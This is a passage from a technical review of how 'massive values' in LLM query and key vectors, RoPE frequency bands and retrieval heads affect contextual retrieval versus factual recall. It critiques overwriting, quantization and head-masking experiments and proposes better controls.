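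None of the replacements is close to those normal values. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its own average, but the average here is taken over all dimensions, so using it is closer to setting the entries to zero. This experiment therefore can't distinguish large values that vary with the prompt from large constants. Replacing each entry with the average of its own dimension in its own head would distinguish them.

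These variants also covered only contextual tasks. The comparison with factual recall rests on replacement by the overall average alone.

### Models without RoPE

Jin and colleagues repeated the overwriting in two models without RoPE, using GSM8K and Cities.

| Model | GSM8K | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 5.0% → 2.0% | 76.0% → 60.1% |
| Jamba-1.5-mini | 72.8% → 50.2% | 96.5% → 75.2% |

Both models lost accuracy on both tasks. Jin and colleagues infer that the large values in models without RoPE mix positional and semantic information, whereas RoPE lets a model keep the two separate.

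The results provide little evidence for this explanation. OPT-2.7B solved only one GSM8K problem in 20 before the overwriting, so its loss on that task is almost uninformative. Jamba-1.5-mini is more informative, but its 21-point loss on Cities is within the range of the three RoPE models. It differs from them mainly on GSM8K, where it kept 69% of its original accuracy and they kept 5–19%.

Jamba's design could explain that difference even if RoPE plays no part. Its many recurrent layers, like its attention layers, carry information forward from earlier in the prompt. Overwriting queries and keys leaves the recurrent layers intact, so the model can still use much of that information. A better test would compare two models that use attention in every layer and differ only in whether they use RoPE.

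### A false statement before the question

The knowledge-conflict test sets a model's stored knowledge against its prompt. Jin and colleagues created it by adding a false statement to the Cities questions. In their example, the prompt claims that geographical knowledge has changed and New York has become a city in the United Kingdom, then asks whether New York is still a city in the United States. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the real world, so a model scores well by disregarding the false statement.

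When the prompt included a false statement, the intact Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50%. With their largest values overwritten, both scored clearly higher, although the paper shows this result only in a chart. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false statement reduced the intact models to guessing, while the altered models could no longer process it and relied on the facts stored in their weights.

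This result is the most persuasive evidence of a selective effect, because general damage would normally lower the score, but here it rose. The damaged models must also have read part of the prompt correctly. To answer, they had to connect New York with the United States and recognise what was being asked, and all of that information comes from the prompt too.

However, an accuracy of 50% doesn't have to mean that a model is answering at random. Suppose every added statement places the city in a country that is neither its real one nor the one in the question. A model that follows these statements will always answer "no", which is wrong for New York and the United States but right for Lodz and the Dominican Republic. If the correct answer to half of the questions is "no", the model will score 50%. The paper doesn't explain how it altered the questions with false premises, so both interpretations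 are possible. If the intact models did follow the statements, the contrast with the damaged models is even greater than Jin and colleagues suggest.

They relate the result to earlier work in which separate parts of a network handle context and stored facts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found a less clear division, with highly influential attention heads contributing to both at the same time. Overwriting entries in such a head could weaken its use of context but preserve some of its contribution to factual recall.

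### What Jin and colleagues conclude

From these results, Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are critical for contextual knowledge but have only a limited effect on factual recall. They find further support in tests of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, and recommend quantization methods that preserve massive values. In *Massive Activations in DroPE*, Africa (2026) repeated part of the overwriting experiment on Llama-2-7B and found the same difference between contextual tasks and factual recall.

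The first half of this conclusion accurately describes the raw scores for every model and task in the main comparison. The word "limited" is harder to defend for factual recall, where Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost about 20 points on average.

Jin and colleagues also cite the collapse of sentiment classification and the survival of factual recall as evidence that massive values carry the meaning of the text. But a model could fail just as badly at classifying the reviews if it had lost the instruction or the token its heads attend to by default. Qwen2.5-7B's scene about Lena in Stockholm also shows that the model kept at least some of the meaning.

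## How much of the difference between tasks comes from the measurement

Guessing raises some scores in the overwriting experiment far more than others. By guessing alone, a model would get about 50% on true-or-false questions and 20% on AQUA, but almost nothing on GSM8K or passkey retrieval. The tasks also differ in how often the damaged models answered at all, in prompt length and in the number of steps needed to reach a correct answer. Each of these differences could make factual recall look more robust to overwriting than it is.

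### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the true-or-false questions and guesses the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, Llama3-8B's 93.5% on Art means that it knew 87% of the answers, and its 64% after the overwriting means that it knew 28%. It kept 28/87 of its knowledge, or 32%. The same chance-corrected score follows directly from the accuracies:

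(score − guessing rate) / (intact score − guessing rate).

The table applies this to the results of Jin and colleagues, with a guessing rate of 50% for the five factual sets and zero for the last two rows.

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 53% | 77% | 66% |
| Sports | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| Art | 53% | 32% | 42% |
| Technology | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| Celebrity | 75% | 51% | 48% |
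| GSM8K | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Passkey of 6 digits | 2% | 9% | 9% |

Averaged over the factual sets, the models kept between 53% and 62% of their above-chance accuracy, so factual recall also suffered badly. But there is still a gap between the groups, because even the worst factual result (32%) is higher than the best result on GSM8K or the passkey (19%).

The correction changes the comparison between tasks more for the two models without RoPE. Jamba-1.5-mini kept 54% on Cities and 69% on GSM8K, so it lost more of its factual recall than of its arithmetic. OPT-2.7B kept about 40% on both, but its GSM8K score was too low from the start to mean much.

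These figures assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common among the correct answers. If 60% of the Art answers were "yes", a model could score 60% by always saying yes, and Llama3-8B's score of 64% would mean it kept only 12% of its above-chance accuracy. Jin and colleagues don't report the balance of their sets. Six of the twelve sample questions they print have the answer "yes", which suggests an even balance, but twelve questions is a very small sample.

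The correction also assumes that every output contained a usable answer. If 20% of Llama3-8B's outputs on Art did not, its 64% accuracy on all questions would mean 80% accuracy on the ones it answered, and its chance-corrected score would rise from 32% to 69%. If 32% of the outputs were unusable, the model might have lost no knowledge of art. The raw score therefore understates the damage to factual knowledge if the model guessed, and the corrected score overstates it if the model sometimes failed to answer.

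Sampling error matters as well, because the four sets that Jin and colleagues built have only 200 questions each. Llama3-8B's damaged score on Art has a 95% margin of about 7 points, so the corrected value could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Cities has 1,496 statements, and the corresponding range is 74–81%. The two ranges do not overlap, so sampling error does not explain the difference between these two kinds of fact, which a single figure for "factual recall" would obscure.

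### Prompts without an answer

The formula doesn't give a meaningful share when a score falls below the guessing rate. For Gemma2-9B on film reviews, it gives −108%. A more useful calculation puts an upper limit on the share of prompts for which the model gave one of the permitted answers. If those answers were at least as accurate as guessing, that share is at most the score divided by the guessing rate.

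| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (two labels) | 4% | 22% | 13% |
| AQUA (five options) | 83% | 48% | 98% |
| Inequality puzzles (three options) | – | 27% | 9% |

On film reviews, at least 78% of Llama3-8B's outputs and 96% of Gemma2-9B's must have contained no usable verdict, unless the models systematically reversed their verdicts. Jin and colleagues counted such outputs as errors, which is a fair way to measure whether a model completed the task but a poor test of whether it could tell a hostile review from a friendly one.

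Several of the sample outputs read like film reviews. One Llama3-8B output is a complaint about factual errors in a film about Lucille Ball, and it ends by calling the film sloppy. Another begins "I can!", as if replying to the instruction that describes the model as a helpful critic, and then mocks a film with confusing period details. These texts may continue the review in the prompt or copy it, but either way they express a clear opinion. If the opinion in such outputs usually matched the review's label, information about sentiment would have survived the overwriting, at least in a form the model could copy.

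A simple way to find out how much the measurement contributes is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers at the last prompt token. For the reviews, these are the probabilities that the next token is the first token of "Negative" or of "Positive". Comparing the two gives a verdict for every review, whatever the model goes on to write. The same method would work for the puzzles and the factual questions, so no prompt would count as unanswered.

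The damaged models still gave correct one-word verdicts on most of the Cities statements, so they had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions. They failed when the same kind of request came with a long review. The IMDB result therefore suggests that the models lose track of a request in a long prompt. This is still a failure to use context, but it provides little evidence about their ability to judge sentiment.

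### A control with the same effect on attention

Jin and colleagues ran a control experiment that replaced the smallest entries of each query and key. It did almost no harm, but it probably could hardly have done any. Suppose a head has 15 in two of its 128 dimensions and entries with a magnitude of about 1 in the rest. Replacing the smallest entry of a query, about 0.01, with the average, about 0.2, changes the dot product with a typical key by about 0.2. After division by √128, the score changes by about 0.02, which changes a token's weight by about 2%. Replacing one of the 15s with the average changes the score by about 20 for a key that also has 15 in that dimension.

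Even overwriting twenty small entries per vector typically changes a score by only about 0.1, because the effects have random signs and mostly cancel. The control therefore shows that the model tolerates small disturbances, but not whether massive values matter in particular or large disturbances matter wherever they occur.

It is also unclear which values the control replaced. The text says the smallest, but the formula selects the minimum of signed numbers, which is the most negative entry. If the code followed the formula, the control also overwrote large negative entries, up to twenty per vector in the longer runs. It would then have been a much stronger test, and it would be hard to explain why it did no harm if massive values are important in general.

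A better control would disturb ordinary entries enough to affect attention as much as disturbing the massive ones does. Matching the size of the disturbance in the keys is not enough, because each key entry is multiplied by the matching query entry. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* makes this point about rounding errors and finds that the range of query entries varies greatly across dimensions. An error of 0.5 in a key entry adds 0.5 to the dot product if the matching query entry is 1, and 7.5 if it is 15.

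Matching a control to the raw change in scores would be misleading too. *HeadQ* (2026) distinguishes errors in the stored numbers from errors that affect the attention weights, since a change that is constant across positions has no effect after the softmax. Suppose overwriting changes a query's scores for three keys from 2, 1 and 0 to 12, 11 and 7. The changes are 10, 10 and 7, with a root mean square of 9.1. Subtracting their average of 9 leaves 1, 1 and −2, with a root mean square of 1.4. A control matched to 9.1 would be more than six times too strong.

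One would record each head's scores with and without the massive values, subtract the average change for each query, and measure the remainder. One would then add random noise to ordinary dimensions, scaled to leave a remainder of the same size. The scaling has to be done layer by layer, because a disturbance in one layer alters the inputs to the next. Comparing the attention weights directly would also be sensible, since even a large change to the score of a token with negligible weight may have no effect.

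*Kitty* (2025) rounds one key dimension at a time and measures the mean squared difference between the attention scores before and after rounding. It uses this measurement to find which dimensions need more bits, but the same measurement, with the constant part removed, could also calibrate a control.

If the matched noise left retrieval mostly intact, massive values would have a special role in retrieval. If it ruined retrieval and spared half of factual recall, as the original intervention did, the difference between the tasks would be a general consequence of disturbed attention. Testing several strengths of noise would be better than testing one, because the two interventions' contextual scores should be compared where both have reduced factual recall by the same amount.

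### Length, steps and difficulty

The same damage can cause very different losses depending on prompt length. Suppose a head has to find one relevant token among unrelated tokens that all have the same score. The table shows the relevant token's weight when its score is 7 higher than theirs, and when a disturbance has reduced this lead to 4.

| Lead of the relevant token | 20 unrelated tokens | 500 unrelated tokens |
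|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 73% | 10% |

The head still works in the short prompt but barely works in the long one. A statement about Tokyo and a long film review differ in length in roughly the same way, so length alone could explain part of the contrast between Cities and IMDB.

This objection is weaker for passkey retrieval, which failed even in prompts of at most 128 tokens, though that is still several times the length of a Cities prompt. The inequality puzzles are closer in length to the Cities prompts, and the models failed on those too, but mostly because they didn't choose an option. Padding the Cities statements with the filler sentences from the passkey task, and shortening the reviews to one line, would show how much of the difference between tasks comes from length.

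The number of steps is a more serious problem for GSM8K, where one error usually makes the final answer wrong. If a problem takes five steps and each succeeds independently, Llama3-8B's intact accuracy of 76.9% corresponds to a 95% success rate per step, and its damaged accuracy of 4% corresponds to 53%. By this estimate, the model kept 55% of its per-step success rate, which happens to equal its average chance-corrected score on the factual sets. For both Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B the figure is 71%, higher than their factual averages of 62% and 53%.

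I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because the steps aren't independent. They all depend on the same damaged cache, and a model that misreads the problem at the start will fail whatever it does afterwards. But the calculation shows that accuracy can fall from 77% to 4% even if each step of arithmetic is harmed no more than factual recall is. The film review task needs only a one-word answer, so compounding errors can't explain the collapse there, though unanswered prompts can.

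How hard the tasks were for the intact models explains less of the difference. The intact models found every passkey and classified about 95% of the reviews correctly, so these tasks were no harder for them than the factual questions. Intact accuracy also poorly predicts how much accuracy a model keeps on the factual sets. Gemma2-9B started at 81% on Technology and kept 71% of its above-chance accuracy, but it started at 99.7% on Cities and kept only 53%.

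The experiment with false statements about cities is much less vulnerable to these problems. Its prompts are short and need a one-word answer, and if the labels are balanced, neither guessing nor unanswered prompts would raise the damaged models' scores above 50%. The rise in their scores therefore still supports a selective loss of some use of context, but it doesn't show how much of the loss on GSM8K is selective.

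### Rounding the weights

Jin and colleagues present quantization as a second line of evidence, comparing three methods on Llama3-8B. With AWQ and SmoothQuant, performance stayed strong on all tasks. With GPTQ, accuracy on GSM8K and AQUA fell to about 75% of the original, while accuracy on Cities, Sports and Celebrity stayed close to the original. They attribute the difference to massive values, which they say AWQ and SmoothQuant explicitly preserve.

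However, the methods don't isolate massive values. GPTQ and AWQ store only the weights in fewer bits, so neither rounds query or key entries directly. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights to keep each matrix's output close to the original, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most. SmoothQuant also rounds activations, but first shrinks the large ones by moving part of their size into the weights. For example, dividing an input of 30 by 10 and multiplying its weight of 0.2 by 10 leaves their product at 6. The outliers it shrinks are in the inputs to weight matrices, and the input to the query and key matrices is the normalised residual stream.

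SmoothQuant is an 8-bit method, whereas people generally use GPTQ and AWQ at around 4 bits. Jin and colleagues don't give the bit widths for their comparison, so SmoothQuant may have done better simply because it kept more precision. The contrast between GPTQ and AWQ is fairer, but those two methods take different approaches to rounding.

Research on rounded weights also helps explain why impaired models can still do well on true-or-false questions. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete factual statements and checked where the correct answer ranked among all possible next tokens. With 4-bit weights, it often no longer ranked first but typically stayed near the top, for instance in the first five. Such a model would fail an open question about which country Lodz is in, but could easily reject the Dominican Republic as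 the answer. With 2-bit weights, the correct answer fell to ranks in the thousands. Open factual questions would therefore be a stricter test of what survives when massive values are overwritten.

*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate curves for memorisation, application of knowledge and reasoning. Reasoning is nearly 40% more sensitive to the number of bits than the other two, which the paper attributes to errors building up from step to step. Rounding the weights disturbs the whole model, so a larger loss on reasoning than on recall doesn't show that massive values in particular are responsible. Compressing the key-value cache leads to a similar ranking, with world knowledge and common sense the most robust tasks in *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025). However, models trained for multi-step reasoning withstood compression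 better than others in that paper, which fits the step-by-step explanation less well.

### Rounding the keys

Storing keys in fewer bits affects massive values more directly, and the damage depends on which entries share a scaling factor. With one scaling factor per token, the largest entry in a key sets the factor and is preserved, while the ordinary entries round to zero.

Giving each dimension its own scale avoids this. Suppose one dimension ranges from 14.2 to 15.8 over a group of 32 tokens, and another from −1 to 1. Sixteen levels cover the first range in steps of 0.11 and the second in steps of 0.13, so both dimensions keep their variation between tokens. *KIVI* (2024) recommended this per-channel scaling for keys and per-token scaling for values, and it has become the usual reference point for later methods.

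Coarse quantization with one scale per token preserves the massive values and erases the ordinary entries around them. If a model fails under such quantization, the failure can't be evidence that it lost its massive values, which weakens the argument from quantization. This is nearly the opposite of the overwriting experiment, which removes the largest entry and leaves the rest.

*More for Keys, Less for Values* (Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.2% on GSM8K with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, but 54.7% with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values. It concludes that keys need more precision because they have larger norms. *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (Gupta and Li, 2026) tested whether the quantization format was responsible. In passkey retrieval over 16,000 tokens with a Qwen2.5 model, giving the extra bits to the keys rather than the values raised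 the score by 81 points when each token's key had a single scale, but by only 16 points when each key channel had its own.

Most of the apparent fragility of keys in that test therefore came from the shared scale. Gupta and Li didn't measure the outliers themselves, but they tested Qwen2.5, a family in which other work found key dimensions more than 250 times the median. At 2 bits, a scale set by such a large entry leaves almost no precision for the others. The model lost the passkey even though the massive values were still in place, so those values are not sufficient for retrieval. The overwriting experiment addresses the separate question of whether they are necessary.

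Retrieval can still work with very coarse keys if the format is suitable. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) reports that five models found a single fact in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens every time with 2-bit keys and value vectors, using either its own method or KIVI. The models evidently didn't need a precise record of each key. But the shared scale doesn't fully explain why keys are more sensitive than value vectors, since *VecInfer* (2025) found that the difference remained even after a transformation had suppressed the outliers.

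Random noise also disrupts the model more in the keys than in the value vectors, but this difference may come from how the noise was scaled. Gupta and Li added noise with a standard deviation of 3% of each layer's root mean square. The model's preferred next token then matched the undisturbed model's in 61.7% of cases when the noise was in the keys, and in 99.2% when it was in the value vectors. Massive values inflate the root mean square. If two of a key's 128 dimensions are 250 times as large as the rest, 3% of the root mean square is about 0.9 times an ordinary entry, so noise that seems small could obscure most of the key.

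Coarse keys also damage the ability to follow instructions, which matters for the film reviews. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether the model followed instructions. With 6-bit key and value vectors, the model's score fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. The damage was general, since perplexity also rose about 1,800-fold. The loss was more selective in Mistral-7B, which at 4 bits complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

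In eight of nine models, Xu and colleagues traced most of the lost refusals to the keys. They then rounded only the most sensitive layer of each model and compared a shared scale with per-channel scales. Per-channel scales prevented all the damage in Gemma-2-9B and about 55% of it in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, the information needed for refusals seems to lie in ordinary dimensions that lost precision because the outliers stretched the shared scale. Adding 512 to 8,192 filler tokens to the prompt didn't consistently worsen the loss of refusals, which is some evidence against length as a general explanation for failures of this kind.

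Other results are more favourable to Jin and colleagues. *MixKVQ* (2025) links large errors in outlier key dimensions to severe failures on reasoning tasks. *KVarN* (2026) finds that minimising the average rounding error doesn't give the best model, because outliers matter disproportionately. Both findings support taking special care with massive values when compressing a cache, but neither shows that contextual tasks need them more than factual recall does. To show that, one would have to round only the massive dimensions in one version, round ordinary dimensions in another so that the effect on attention is the same, and test both on passkeys and open factual questions.

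## Which query and key dimensions retrieval depends on

Jin and colleagues overwrote large entries in every head at once, so we can't tell from the failures to retrieve passkeys which heads or dimensions the task needed. Other experiments change only the few heads that copy information from distant parts of the prompt, and remove slowly and quickly rotating dimensions separately.

### Finding the heads that copy

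*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) called these heads retrieval heads and found them with the needle-in-a-haystack test. In this test, researchers insert a short sentence (the needle) into a long unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only the needle answers. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day is to have a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park. Passkey retrieval is the same kind of test with a number as the needle.

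As the model writes its answer, a head gets a hit whenever the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies in this way. Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only 3–6% of heads passed, and 45–73% never got a hit. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the cut-off as an adjustable setting.

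Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought the needle-in-a-haystack score below 50 out of 100 in every model. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. Models gave part of the answer when a few heads were masked, such as the sandwich without the park, and invented answers when more were masked. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, so the first token acts as an attention sink for these heads too.

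In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%, and it harmed step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. Masking made little difference when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that these immediate answers come from stored knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation for GSM8K, where the quantities appear only in the prompt. The model probably solves few multi-step problems without writing out the steps, so masking can't lower its accuracy much.

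*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) found a similar effect in agents whose prompts included records of earlier attempts at tasks. Masking the top ten retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, or the top five in Llama-3.1-8B, removed much of the benefit of these records. Masking random heads had little effect.

### The case against fast dimensions

Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argue in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that a head can't use fast-rotating dimensions to retrieve distant information. The answer to a question may be 1,000 tokens back in one prompt and 1,001 in another, and that one-token difference can change the fastest-rotating pair's contribution to the attention score from positive to negative. Over a wide range of distances, the pair's rotation angle can take any value, so no choice of query and key makes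 the contribution reliably positive. Training therefore doesn't favor putting retrieval information in these dimensions.

One experiment tested this in a small model that learned 1,000 queries, keys and value vectors. In each trial, the attention head had to retrieve the right value vector from a random sample of 128 keys, placed at positions up to 2,048. With RoPE, the fast dimensions ended up with small entries, and removing them hardly increased the error, while removing the slow dimensions increased it greatly. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE.

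They then tested three instruction-tuned models on 2,655 questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its attention to the documents, excluding the first token, exceeded a threshold. The table shows accuracy after they masked some of the 128 dimensions in these heads, averaged over prompts with the answer in the first, tenth or last document.

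| Model | Unchanged | 16 fastest masked | 32 fastest masked | 16 slowest masked | 32 slowest masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 55.0% | 53.4% | 27.7% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 46.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 61.3% | 56.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |

The models could do without the fastest quarter of the dimensions in these heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slow dimensions mattered most at long distances. Masking the 16 slowest lowered its accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but raised it slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%, when the answer was in the last document, next to the question. This pattern was weaker in OLMo-2 and absent in Qwen2.5, whose accuracy was about 20% wherever the answer was.

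Qwen2.5's 0.6% is also too low for failed retrieval alone to explain. The questions are about real-world facts, and the model should know some of the answers without any documents. Masking 32 slow dimensions must therefore have damaged its general ability to answer questions.

### Removing slow dimensions from OLMo-2

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the comparison with more controls. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters hidden in text from old books, and only an exact copy counted as correct. To find retrieval heads more quickly, Bayram measured how often each head's strongest attention fell on the needle as the answer began. In OLMo-2-7B, 87 of 1,024 heads passed the 0.1 threshold.

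Bayram first removed whole heads by setting their outputs to zero and tested the models on prompts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Removing OLMo-2's 87 retrieval heads reduced its accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing 87 other heads at random left it at 100%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 58%, while removing 58 random heads had no effect on accuracy.

The second experiment kept the heads but zeroed some of their dimensions. Bayram chose the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2, about a third of its retrieval heads, and used 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens with the needle in the middle. The third column below gives the largest angle any slow pair turns over the roughly 2,048 tokens between the needle and the question, calculated from OLMo-2's RoPE base of 500,000.

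| Dimensions zeroed, of 128 | Slow pairs removed | Largest rotation | Accuracy, slowest zeroed | Accuracy, random ones zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60–63 | 0.5° | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 56–63 | 1.2° | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 48–63 | 6° | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 40–63 | 32° | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 32–63 | 166° | 7% | 37.5% |

Exact scoring makes the damage look greater than it is. If the model copied each of the five characters independently, an exact-match score of 17.5% would correspond to about 71% of characters correct. The difference from the result for random dimensions is still very large.

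The angles in the table suggest that retrieval relies on slow dimensions because they can match content at any distance. Bayram instead concludes that it relies on them because they encode long-range position. Pairs 48 to 63 turn by at most 6 degrees between the needle and the question, so their contributions are almost the same at every distance in the prompt and are a poor indicator of position. Pairs with very long arrows are an exception. If the query and key arrows both have length 12, a turn of 6 degrees can change the score by up to 1.4 and a token's weight by up to a factor of four, so a rotary offset feature could still work in this range.

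Bayram also zeroed the 16 slowest dimensions in 30 other heads from the same layers, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The effect therefore depends on which heads lose the dimensions. On text without a needle, zeroing these 16 dimensions in the retrieval heads raised OLMo-2's perplexity by only 0.9%, from 2.17 to 2.19.

This perplexity check offers limited reassurance because Bayram ran it only with 16 dimensions zeroed, when the model still found 88.5% of the passphrases, and not with 32, when retrieval collapsed. A perplexity of 2.17 is also very low for ordinary prose, so the eight test passages were probably repetitive or familiar from training and may not have been a demanding test of general language ability.

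### Different models, different sets of heads

In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in 30 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 31%, averaged over three runs. Each pair of these dimensions rotates by less than 1.4 degrees over the whole prompt. When Bayram extended one run from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell from 28% to 22%. The damage was less confined to retrieval than in OLMo-2, since perplexity rose by about 10% and accuracy fell to 92% when other heads lost the same dimensions. Bayram also cites Chiang and Yogatama's finding that masking slow dimensions harms performance on GSM8K, whose prompts are short.

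Removing all 58 retrieval heads from Qwen2.5 left accuracy at 58%, so zeroing an eighth of the dimensions in 30 heads did more harm than removing all 58. Part of the difference may come from the shorter prompts that Bayram included when removing whole heads. But *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), on models that process images and text, suggests another reason. Changing the query alters where a head attends, but the head still adds a mixture of value vectors to the residual stream. A head without its slow dimensions can therefore copy the wrong tokens, whereas a deleted head adds nothing. Some of the slow dimensions may keep attention away from irrelevant tokens, as the offset and sink accounts propose.

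The same paper shows that the heads that attend to a target only partly overlap with the heads that copy it. It ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the relevant image, and separately by how much recoverable information they write into the residual stream. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Bayram's method measures only attention, so it may include heads that attend to the needle without copying it.

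The number of heads changed matters as much as the number of dimensions. Bayram varied the share of retrieval heads changed and zeroed an eighth of the dimensions in each of those heads, either slow or fast ones. The next table shows how much lower accuracy was with slow dimensions zeroed than with fast ones zeroed.

| Model | About 30% of retrieval heads | 50–62% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (101 retrieval heads) | 4.5 points | 58.5 points | 97.5 points |
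| Mistral-7B (97 retrieval heads) | 0.5 points | 22.5 points | 69 points |

Testing only 30 heads would have suggested that Mistral-7B doesn't need its slow dimensions, presumably because the untouched heads can still copy the passphrase. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the slow dimensions from all 45 retrieval heads produced a gap of 45 points.

The controls clearly failed only once, also in Mistral-7B. In a run on half of the model's retrieval heads, zeroing slow dimensions in other heads reduced accuracy to 0%, a much larger loss than zeroing them in the retrieval heads caused. In another run with the same share of heads, accuracy in the control was 58.5%. Bayram attributes the failure to the method used to detect retrieval heads, and supports this with a stricter method that measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. Zeroing the slow dimensions of heads chosen this way reduced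 accuracy to 0%, while doing the same to other heads left it at 100%.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods chose sets of heads that shared only about a quarter of their members, but both sets were necessary for retrieval. The conclusion about slow dimensions is stronger as a result, because it does not depend on one choice of heads. Both sets were necessary, so neither method found all the heads that retrieval depends on.

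### Weight size, activation size and frequency

Bayram also ranked each head's dimensions by query weight size, the sum of the absolute values in a dimension's row of the query matrix. Zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest sums in OLMo-2's 30 retrieval heads left accuracy at 100%, and zeroing the 16 with the smallest left it at 98.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the dimensions with the largest weights also left accuracy near 100%. Unlike frequency, weight size therefore did not predict how much zeroing dimensions reduced accuracy.

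This seems to conflict with two earlier results. Chiang and Yogatama found that query weights are generally larger in slower dimensions, and Jin and colleagues found that retrieval fails without massive values, which also lie in slow dimensions. If the largest weights and the massive values were in the same slow dimensions, removing the dimensions with the largest weights should have made retrieval fail.

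The rows with the largest weights need not produce the largest query or key entries, because the size of an entry depends on the input as well as the weights. Suppose a row has 100 weights of 0.1, each multiplying a channel that holds 1 or −1 at random. The weights add up to 10, but the products largely cancel, so the entry is typically about 1. Another row, with a single weight of 0.5 on a channel that always holds 20, has a much smaller total weight but an entry of 10. *VAR-Q* found that in image and video generators, too, row size alone misses most of the largest key dimensions.

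Bayram's weight totals are an even weaker guide to massive values in Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, because they leave out learned parameters that also affect the queries and keys. Qwen2.5 adds a learned constant to every query and key entry, and a large constant can produce a massive value in a row with small weights. OLMo-2 uses QK-norm, with a learned gain for each dimension. Weight size also doesn't consistently distinguish retrieval heads from other heads. Retrieval heads have larger query weights in OLMo-2 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5, with no reliable difference in the two Llama models that Bayram tested.

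The test was also mild, because Bayram ranked dimensions by weight only for sets of 16. In OLMo-2, removing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered retrieval by only 11.5 points. Removing the 32 slowest made retrieval collapse, but there is no result for removing the 32 with the largest weights. Ranking by frequency removes both dimensions of a pair, whereas ranking by weight may remove only one dimension from each of 16 pairs.

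So Bayram's result does not show that massive values are unimportant for retrieval. The slow dimensions whose removal ruined retrieval may not even contain them. For a base of 500,000 and OLMo-2's training length of 4,096 tokens, the formula of Oka and colleagues puts the band of longest key pairs at position 34. Their measured bands were up to 19% higher, which would be about position 41. The pairs removed from OLMo-2, 48 to 63, lie beyond that. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest entries are at a position equivalent to pair 52 of 64, while Bayram removed pairs 56 to 63 from the 7B model. These estimates are rough, since the first is an average over heads and the second comes from a smaller model. If they are right, retrieval needs slow dimensions with values of ordinary size, and it can fail even when most of the massive values are left intact.

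Nobody in this line of work has directly tested the massive values inside retrieval heads. A direct test would be to record each retrieval head's queries and keys, find the dimensions that pass the five-times rule, and overwrite only those. The results could be compared with those from overwriting equally slow dimensions of ordinary size in the same heads. Overwriting the massive values in all the other heads instead would show whether passkey retrieval fails because of damage outside the retrieval heads, for example in heads that can no longer attend to a sink by default.

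### Training data and distance

The frequencies a model uses also depend on the distances in its training data. In the theory of Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, the best frequency for information up to W tokens back is π/W. For a needle 2,048 tokens away, this is 0.0015 radians per token, which is pair 32 in OLMo-2. But the model had lost most of its accuracy when only pairs 48 to 63 were missing. The theory is about how well a pair separates one distance from another, while the experiment tested whether the model could find a passphrase, which it has to recognise at any distance.

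Natural language has no single W, because its dependencies range from neighbouring words to whole documents. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie measured how much information one token provides about another in a large training dataset, and found that it falls quickly over short distances but remains above zero over long ones. This fits Oka and colleagues' finding that longer training texts move the band towards slower pairs.

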